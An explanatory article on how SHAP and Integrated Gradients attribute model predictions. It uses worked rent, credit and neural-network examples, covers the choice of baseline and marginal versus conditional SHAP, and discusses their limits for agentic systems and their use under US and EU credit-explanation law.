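# Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients: what they explain about a prediction and what they leave unexplained about a system

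## What a feature attribution is and what counts as system behaviour

Feature attribution methods are used to explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model, such as a credit score or an image label. They give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Two of the best-known methods are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Integrated Gradients. Developers use these numbers to find faults in their models. The numbers can also be offered as a reason for a result, for instance to a doctor who wants to know which part of a retinal scan led to a diagnosis.

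SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have roots in the economics of sharing gains and costs. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game, which gives each player an average of what they add to the groups the other players could form. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the payoff. Earlier work had also done this, but the paper showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference input to the actual one. This method corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Shapley and Robert Aumann published in 1974.

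SHAP and Integrated Gradients were designed for models that turn one input into one output. Many AI products now consist of a language model that keeps notes, uses search engines and booking sites, and acts over many steps. How much an attribution can explain about such a product's behaviour depends on what the method computes, which a very small model is enough to show.

### A model with two features

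For the purposes of attribution a model is a function: a fixed list of features goes in and a number comes out. A feature is one input, such as a person's income, a pixel or a word. Take an invented model that estimates the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, from its floor area in square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres:

rent = 200 + 15 × area − 40 × distance

For a flat of 80 square metres, 2 kilometres from the centre, the model outputs 1,320 euros. There is no definite explanation for that figure without another output to compare it with. Suppose the average flat in the data has 60 square metres and is 5 kilometres from the centre, which gives 900 euros. The explanation then has to cover the difference of 420 euros. The 20 extra square metres account for 15 × 20 = 300 euros, and being 3 kilometres closer accounts for 40 × 3 = 120 euros.

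The 900 euros are the baseline, the reference input or average output from which one measures the contributions. With this baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give exactly 300 and 120. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive each contribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. (Their formula mistakenly gives the model's constant, here 200, as the starting value, but the contributions reach 1,320 only if they start from 900.) Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers because the sensitivity of a linear function is the same at every point of the path. The contributions also sum to the whole gap between the baseline and the prediction, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

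Nobody disputes this answer, because the effect of each feature is independent of the other. The area adds 300 euros whether it changes before or after the distance. Few models of practical interest work this way. If the model added more per square metre close to the centre, part of the 420 euros would appear only when both features changed together. That part is an interaction, and a method needs a rule for splitting it between the two features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients use different rules.

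### Why this output and not another

Even in the linear case, the scores depend on the comparison. Suppose the same flat is compared with a neighbour's, which also has 80 square metres but lies 6 kilometres out, and for which the model's output is 1,160 euros. The gap is now 160 euros, and distance accounts for all of it. The contribution of floor area has dropped from 300 euros to zero, although the model, the flat and its output have not changed. Both sets of scores are right. A feature attribution is an answer to a contrastive question, "why this output and not the baseline output?", so a score is incomplete without its baseline. The baseline can be a single person, as in the example in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) of explaining why a model assigns a higher risk of stroke to person A than to person B.

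Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by implicitly comparing what happened with a situation where the cause is absent. For image models, they represent absence with a black image. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) have whoever asks the question choose the baseline. If a student wants to know why grading software gave an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with the essays that received an A-, the next grade up, rather than with every essay in the pool.

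Their loan example quantifies the difference. A model uses five features to estimate whether a borrower will default, and it gives a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high for acceptance. Measured against all applications, whose average score is 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributes 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contribute 0.00 to two decimal places. Measured against accepted applications only, whose average is 0.05, those three features contribute 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts still contribute the most, at 0.11, so the main reason is the same. But an applicant who wants to know how this application differed from the successful ones would wrongly conclude from the first set of contributions that income and credit score played no part.

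### Averages and inner workings

The explanations so far each concern one output and are usually called local attributions. To describe a model as a whole, people often average local attributions over many cases. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the common method, which is to average the absolute values of each feature's attributions and rank the features by the result. Ignoring the signs makes sense in the rent model because, with the average flat as baseline, each feature's signed contributions average exactly zero over the data. However, the ranking then doesn't show whether a feature pushed outputs up or down.

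Averages also hide rare effects. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) computed SHAP values for a model of the risk of death, with 79 features and 14,407 people from an American health survey. Some medical measurements ranked low on average but strongly affected the prediction for the few people whose values lay far outside the normal range. The paper therefore plots each person as a separate dot beside the usual bar chart.

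The same thing can happen inside a single local attribution when the baseline is a large set of cases. Merrick and Taly explained a model's estimate of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. Averaged over all the reference hours, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals and the temperature 47. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual reference hours, the time of day was the largest contribution. Its contribution was positive against some hours and negative against others, so these nearly cancelled in the average.

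Neither a local attribution nor an average of many describes how the model computes its output. A program that calculates the rent by multiplying and adding receives the same attributions as one that looks it up in an enormous table, provided the two always return the same rents. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to have this property. Training can end with different internal settings that implement the same function, and they did not want explanations to depend on which settings it happened to reach. They also acknowledge in their conclusion that their method does not address the network's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

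How a model computes its output, which these methods treat as incidental, can matter a good deal for safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that of two models with identical behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. The danger is greatest when the models behave identically on the inputs developers tested but differently on others. Barez and colleagues consider input attribution useful for triage and debugging but insufficient on its own for understanding how a model processes its inputs. Researchers can also apply the same techniques to a network's neurons and layers, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls component attribution, but the analysis still covers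 only one model.

### Components, trajectories and systems

In a deployed product, "component" has a broader meaning and can refer to a model, a rule, a tool, a memory store or one of several agents. An agent is a program in which a model, usually a language model, chooses actions one after another to pursue a goal. A lender that uses a model to predict loan defaults and rejects every application above a certain score already has a system of two components, the model and the rejection rule. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, reasoning, memory, planning and action as typical components of more elaborate systems, often spread over several agents.

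When such a system runs, it produces a trajectory, which *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sequence of states, actions and observations. The state is what the system holds at a given step, such as its notes. An action might be a call to a booking site, and the observation is what the call returns. The paper treats success and failure as properties of the whole sequence, not of any one decision. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "trajectory" in much the same way in its guidance on testing agents, and distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may end by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

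System-level behaviour belongs to a whole trajectory, or to several components together, and no single output contains it. Suppose a customer in London asks a travel assistant for a flight on "3/4", meaning 3 April. At step 1 the assistant writes "departure 4 March" in its notes. It then looks up the nearest airport, searches for flights on 4 March, compares prices, picks a fare and fills in the passenger's details. At step 7 it books a flight for the wrong day.

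An analyst could apply feature attribution to the output at step 7. The features would be the words in the model's input, and "4 March" in the notes would presumably get a high score. This would correctly explain that output, because the model would have booked another flight if the notes had contained a different date. But it would not help the customer, who wants to know why the assistant had the wrong date and why nothing caught the mistake in six further steps.

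The mistake is in the output at step 1, and an attribution there might well trace it to the characters "3/4". But whether a wrong booking follows also depends on the later steps and on who is asking. If the assistant had read the date back to the customer before paying, the same output would have caused only a delay of a few seconds. For an American customer, it would have been right.

Engineers knew this pattern long before language models. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quotes her principle that "safety is a system property, not a component property" and her finding that accidents seldom come from one broken part. Unintended interactions among the parts play a large role. Zhu and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents with a hypothetical case in which a perception error narrows the system's reasoning two steps later, affects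 its choice of tool after four steps and causes a visible failure after seven. They conclude that explanations of the separate components cannot be combined into an explanation of the failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a growing agreement that conventional explanation methods are limited when applied to agents. The agreement may be narrower than it sounds, because the two research papers cited for it, by Zhu and colleagues and by Chaduvula and colleagues, both come largely from the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Zhu's paper is an argument without experiments.

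However, the function being attributed need not be a single model. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean, because each summarises a function and suits some questions but not others. For any attribution, one can therefore ask which function it was computed for and whether that function includes the thing to be explained. At step 7 of the booking, the function mapped the words in front of the model to its next action, so it included the choice of flight but not the origin of the wrong date. An analyst could define a wider function that takes the assistant's tools or its earlier steps as inputs and returns 1 if the customer gets the right flight and 0 otherwise. That function would include the failure, but the analyst would also have to assign values to runs that never took place, such as one in which the assistant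 has no notes.

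## SHAP applied to one credit decision

The two features of the rent model did not interact, so every method divided the gap in the same way. Features that predict credit risk usually do interact. In this invented example, a lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. L is 1 if the applicant has a late payment on record and 0 if not. H is 1 if the applicant uses most of their credit card limit and 0 if not.

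risk = 0.05 + 0.10 × L + 0.05 × H + 0.20 × L × H

The last term is an interaction, because it adds 0.20 only for applicants who have both problems. An applicant with neither has a risk of 0.05, which is the baseline. An applicant with both has a risk of 0.40, and SHAP splits the 0.35 increase between the late payment and the card use.

### Averaging over orders

SHAP starts from the model's output when only some of the applicant's features are present. Each set S of present features is called a coalition, and the model's output for it is the coalition value v(S). Absent features take their baseline values, which are 0 for both L and H. The coalition values are 0.05 with neither feature present, 0.15 with L alone, 0.10 with H alone and 0.40 with both.

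To compute the Shapley values, we add the features one at a time. If L comes first, it raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.15, a contribution of 0.10, and H then adds another 0.25. If H comes first, it contributes only 0.05, and L then adds 0.30. We have no reason to prefer either order, so each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both, which is 0.20 for L and 0.15 for H.

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

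φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, this share is always 1/2, as in the calculation by hand. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S.

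Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write out both for games and for model predictions:

- Efficiency: this is the older name for completeness, which here requires the two scores to sum to 0.35.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same contribution.
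- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a lender averages the outputs of two models, each feature's contribution is the average of its contributions in the two.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats. They also mistakenly write that the null player axiom follows from the other three. A rule that gives every feature an equal share of the gap satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it violates the null player axiom because it gives a share even to features that never change anything.

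Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from different conditions. The most important is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. Without this property, a lender could make its model depend more heavily on late payments, and the score for late payments could fall.

### The interaction disappears into the scores

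L's score of 0.20 is its own effect of 0.10 plus half of the interaction. H's score of 0.15 is its own effect of 0.05 plus the other half. By symmetry, the Shapley value always splits an interaction between two features equally, since neither can produce any of it alone.

Nobody can recover the interaction from the finished scores. Suppose another lender uses the model

risk = 0.05 + 0.20 × L + 0.15 × H

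which has no interaction at all. The same applicant again gets a risk of 0.40 against a baseline of 0.05, and the SHAP values are again 0.20 and 0.15. Yet the two models have different consequences for the applicant. Suppose both lenders refuse anyone with a risk above 0.18. At the first lender, an applicant who brought down their card use would have a risk of 0.15 and would get the loan. At the second, the risk would be 0.25 and the answer would still be no.

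Explaining the refusal instead of the risk does not help. Let the output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The first lender refuses only applicants with both problems, so the feature added second contributes 1. The second lender refuses applicants with either problem, so the feature added first contributes 1. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives each feature 0.5 for both lenders, so the scores don't show whether a lender refuses applicants for either problem or only for both.

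An analyst can calculate interactions between features separately. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes an extension of SHAP for tree-based models that estimates an interaction index, a generalisation of the Shapley value. This adds scores for pairs of features, which a bar chart with one score per feature does not show.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

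Setting absent features to 0 worked because 0 meant "no problem" for both features. Income and age have no such neutral value, and most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP therefore usually replaces absent features with values from a population and averages the model's outputs. There are two ways to choose those values.

Marginal SHAP, which many papers call interventional, draws values for the absent features from the whole population, regardless of the values of the present ones. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, draws them only from people who share the applicant's values on the present features. The two methods give the same attributions when the features are independent, but can differ a great deal when they are correlated.

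Suppose the model is risk = 0.05 + 0.30 × L, which does not depend on card use. In the population, however, everyone with a late payment (L = 1) also has high card use (H = 1), and nobody else does. Half the population has both. The average risk is 0.20, and an applicant with L = H = 1 gets 0.35, so the gap to explain is 0.15.

| Features present | Marginal coalition value | Conditional coalition value |
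|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| H only | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| L and H | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two methods differ only in the row for H alone. Marginal SHAP fills in L from the whole population, half of whom have a late payment, so the average stays at 0.20. Conditional SHAP uses only people with high card use, all of whom have a late payment, so the average rises to 0.35. In marginal SHAP, L contributes 0.15 in either order and H contributes nothing. In conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first contributes 0.15 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.075.

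Both sets of scores satisfy the four axioms, which apply to the coalition values, so the axioms give no reason to prefer either set. H is a null player in the marginal column of the table but not in the conditional one.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on what one wants to explain. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it always gives zero to a feature the model does not use, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal SHAP for most explanations, including those of loan decisions, where the applicant needs to understand the bank's particular model.

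They tested this on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values. Then they set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear, fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was certain in advance because, as in the rent model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that results from moving the feature to its average, so no other ranking could have done better. The test confirms what marginal SHAP measures, but it doesn't show that applicants would find it more useful.

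Chen and colleagues' test in favour of conditional SHAP used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did, because it gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. A researcher looking for genes to study further would want this. However, they also found that an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, achieves some of the same effect by itself.

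Assigning importance to unused features can be informative in lending, too. When Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, conditional SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with features that the model did use. Conditional SHAP could similarly show that a credit model depends indirectly on a characteristic that the lender left out on purpose. Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division, recall the 2019 Apple Card case in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog. Women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. Marginal SHAP would correctly give gender a score of zero in such a model, but that score might falsely reassure people. Chen and colleagues add that a plain correlation analysis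 can also find features that stand in for an omitted one.

The copied feature exposes a weakness in each version. Marginal SHAP runs the model on an applicant with high card use and no late payment, though the population contains no such person. This didn't affect the scores here because the model ignores H, but a complex model's output may be arbitrary for a combination that never occurred in its training data. Conditional SHAP avoids such applicants, but its scores depend on which features are listed. If the lender recorded a third exact copy of the late payment, each of the three would get 0.05, and the late payment would look a third as important as when it is listed alone.

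### The causal argument

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is right on causal grounds. They trace the dispute to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. Observing that someone has high card use gives a lender evidence about late payments, but when an analyst types a 1 into the model's field for card use, the field for late payments does not change. Explaining the model means setting its inputs, so values for the absent features should be drawn from the whole population.

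This reverses the original justification of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then made the calculation manageable by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version should have been the definition, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages made it worse.

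The argument settles what causes the model's output, but an applicant may be asking about causes in the world, such as whether using their cards less would make them more likely to get the loan. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, in which changing a feature also changes the features it causes. In the copied-feature example, the result depends on why late payments and high card use occur together. If losing a job causes both, changing card use doesn't affect late payments, and the scores are the marginal ones, 0.15 for late payments and 0 for card use. If high card use causes late payments, changing card use also changes late payments and therefore the model's output, and each feature gets 0.075. The population data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the causal relationships from another source.

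*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. The marginal version seems the better default for explaining a refusal, because the applicant's complaint is about what the lender's model did with the data. But readers of a SHAP chart need to know which version produced it, because the values of zero and 0.075 for H look equally authoritative.

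### The number of coalitions

Two features have four coalitions, and each additional feature doubles the number. A model with 20 features has about a million coalitions, and one with 50 has about 1.1 quadrillion. The value of each coalition may itself be an average over thousands of people. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of features grows.

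An obvious shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually gets more out of the same number of model runs. It turns the problem into a regression. One looks for a simple additive formula, the baseline plus a fixed number for each feature present, that comes as close as possible to the coalition values. A coalition of s out of n features gets the weight

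(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three have a weight of 0.25 and coalitions of two have 0.125. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they show a feature almost alone or almost last. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the baseline and the actual output exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that the best fit with these weights gives the Shapley values.

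We can check this on the first loan model. The two scores must sum to 0.35, and the formula should come as close as possible to 0.15 for L alone and 0.10 for H alone, with both errors weighted equally. The closest fit predicts 0.25 and 0.20, which overshoots each target by 0.10. Subtracting the baseline of 0.05 gives 0.20 for L and 0.15 for H, as before. Each error is half of the interaction between L and H, which an additive formula cannot represent.

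Regression saves computation only when the formula is fitted to a sample of the coalitions, which introduces some error. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of SHAP, reports that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging a small sample of orders. The paper compared the two methods on two decision trees, one that used 10 features and another that used only 3 of 100.

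TreeSHAP is a faster method for models made of decision trees, which put each case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf with an output value. When the applicant is compared with one reference person, a coalition reaches a particular leaf only if it includes every feature for which only the applicant's value passes the tests, and excludes every feature for which only the reference person's value passes. Features for which both values pass make no difference, and if neither value passes for some feature, no coalition reaches that leaf. A formula can therefore calculate the leaf's effect on the scores from its output value and the numbers of required and excluded features, without listing the coalitions. The result is exact for that comparison, and the computation grows with the size of the trees instead of doubling with each added feature.

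These shortcuts do little for conditional SHAP. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that it requires estimates of how the features depend on one another, which are hard to obtain. Even for a linear model, where the marginal version takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature, the exact conditional method of Chen and colleagues takes twice as much computation with each additional feature. They reduce the burden by doing that computation once for a whole data set, but they have to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

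### The Bank of England staff test

Faster algorithms do not solve the problem of correlated features. To measure how much the problem matters, Cickovic and Serafino generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one set and correlated in the other, though mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both sets the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the researchers knew the true order of importance.

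They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each data set. They ranked the features with SHAP and three other popular methods: LIME, which fits a simple model around one case; partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies; and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces a model's accuracy. They repeated everything 500 times and compared the rankings for the top 10 features with the true ones, using a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

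Agreement was close to 1 for every method when the features were independent, but when they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions, which they present as their own view, not the Bank's.

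These results are a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of what causes default. They are weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes models, because the test compares the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each trained model computes. When features are correlated, a model can predict well while relying on a substitute for the true cause, and equally good models can rely on different substitutes. A method that describes such a model accurately should rank the substitute highly, but this test would count that ranking as an error.

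In linear regression, marginal SHAP averaged over a data set ranks features by the size of the learned weight times the feature's typical distance from its average. Correlation between features can disturb this ranking only by changing the weights that the regression learns, and the ranking would then reflect a fault in the model rather than in SHAP. The test also concerns average rankings, so it does not show how often the explanation of a single refusal would be wrong.

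Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features, under headings such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score per group. This would work well in the copied-feature example, because late payments and card use would together get 0.15, and marginal and conditional SHAP would agree. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend changing inputs in a structured way and watching the output. They consider conditional and causal SHAP impractical for routine use because few projects have the necessary estimates or a reliable causal diagram.

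### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

A lender can use SHAP to write a refusal letter by ranking the features by how much they raised the applicant's estimated risk and naming the top few. In the United States, whether this is enough depends on Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender's stated reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient.

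CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the reasons to relate to factors that the lender's system actually scored. A lender that relied on conditional SHAP in the copied-feature example could therefore send an unlawful letter by naming card use. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. SHAP provides more detail than this because it gives each factor a direction and a size.

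The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons, which differ in their baseline. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark. For a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, the calculation is the same as marginal SHAP with the chosen group as the reference population. A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so SHAP creates them by dividing each interaction among the factors involved. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but it does not mention SHAP, and it is not obvious what similarity would mean for a model on which neither of the two described methods can be used.

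Some reasons for refusing credit come from outside the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the letter must name the bankruptcy. If a computer scores the application first and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review. Even an accurate SHAP analysis of the risk model would give the wrong reasons in both cases, because the model did not make the decision.

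Recent changes have left these duties in place. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on denial reasons (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). One had confirmed that the duty also applies to lenders who use complex algorithms, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault (*CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*). But the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawals did not change the statutes, the regulations or the official interpretations. The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. They concern disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special purpose credit programmes.

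### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that phrase means.

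In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that people have a genuine right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to hand over its formula, among other things, but the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".

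A short list of SHAP values could contribute to such an explanation. It is more concise than a formula, and marginal SHAP values assign no importance to data that the model ignores. The list may also reveal less about the model, which matters to companies that want to protect trade secrets. The Court does not let them refuse to explain a decision on that ground alone. They must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

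Under the judgment, the Austrian court could also find it sufficient, for example, to tell the applicant to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The identical SHAP values of the two loan models don't provide this information. Both lenders could truthfully report 0.20 for the late payment and 0.15 for card use, although lower card use would have secured the loan at only one of them. A lender can easily find out by running its model again with the changed value, but the result covers only the present decision, not how the refusal might affect the applicant's next one.

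CK's case had a more basic problem. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it gave her suggested very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. SHAP cannot detect such a discrepancy because it explains whichever model the analyst applies it to, and its scores would have added up correctly for the favourable assessment too. The Court held that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile the operator had relied on, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it arrived at that result.

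## Integrated Gradients applied to a neural network's output

A credit model may have a few dozen features, but an image classifier has at least one for every pixel, so even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has at least 10,000 features. Nobody can run a network on every coalition of that many features. Computing gradients takes less computation. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly, and the software that trains networks computes the gradients for all features in one pass. In a linear model the gradients are the weights, so an obvious method is to multiply each feature's gradient by its value.

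### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues show how this method fails on a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common neural network function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a network with one input, x, that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives x an attribution of 0, even though x is the only feature and raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation.

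Integrated Gradients uses the gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network, x the input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average gradient of F with respect to feature i along that line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

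Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The gradient at the input violates this axiom. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because its scores sum to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. If only one feature has changed, that feature must receive the whole difference.

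Implementation invariance is the property from the rent example, that models with identical outputs receive identical attributions. Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), deal with saturation by passing differences in activity back through the layers, and they violate this axiom. Consider the networks

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

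The two networks return the same output for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, both return 1, and Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP also gives the same attributions for networks with identical outputs, since it too uses only the function's outputs.

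### The calculation in practice

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, m:

1. Choose a baseline, and create m inputs at equal distances along the line, the last of which is the actual input.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen output, such as the score for "goldfinch", at each of them.
3. Average the gradients for each feature and multiply by the feature's difference from the baseline.
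4. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with the gap between the two outputs. If they differ by too much, increase m.

With five steps in the one-input example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is 20% too low. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the gap, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Comparing the total with the gap can only reveal errors in the arithmetic, because the exact attributions sum to the gap for any baseline, including a badly chosen one.

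Integrated Gradients has exposed faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, and several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. A chemist would expect these attributions to differ. The cause was the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. The attributions did not identify this cause, but they helped the developers find it.

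### The relation to Shapley values

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can agree even when features interact. In the first loan model of the previous section, the gradient for the late payment L is 0.10 + 0.20 × H. H rises from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline, so the average gradient for L is 0.20. For H the average is 0.15. These averages equal the SHAP values and, like them, do not show the interaction.

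SHAP changes the features one after another, whereas Integrated Gradients changes them all together, in proportion. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is zero for both, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. In SHAP, whichever feature changes first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over the two orders. Both answers are defensible, since Integrated Gradients credits the feature that limits the output, while SHAP's equal split reflects the fact that neither feature can raise the output alone.

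The straight line from baseline to input comes from the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule to players who can join a game bit by bit. If each feature is a heap of many tiny grains, and the grains from all the heaps join in random order, then at any moment about the same fraction of every heap has joined, which corresponds to a point on the straight line. A feature's attribution is the total that its grains add to the output. In the economic version, the heaps are the amounts that different customers demand from a shared project, and the attributions are their shares of its cost.

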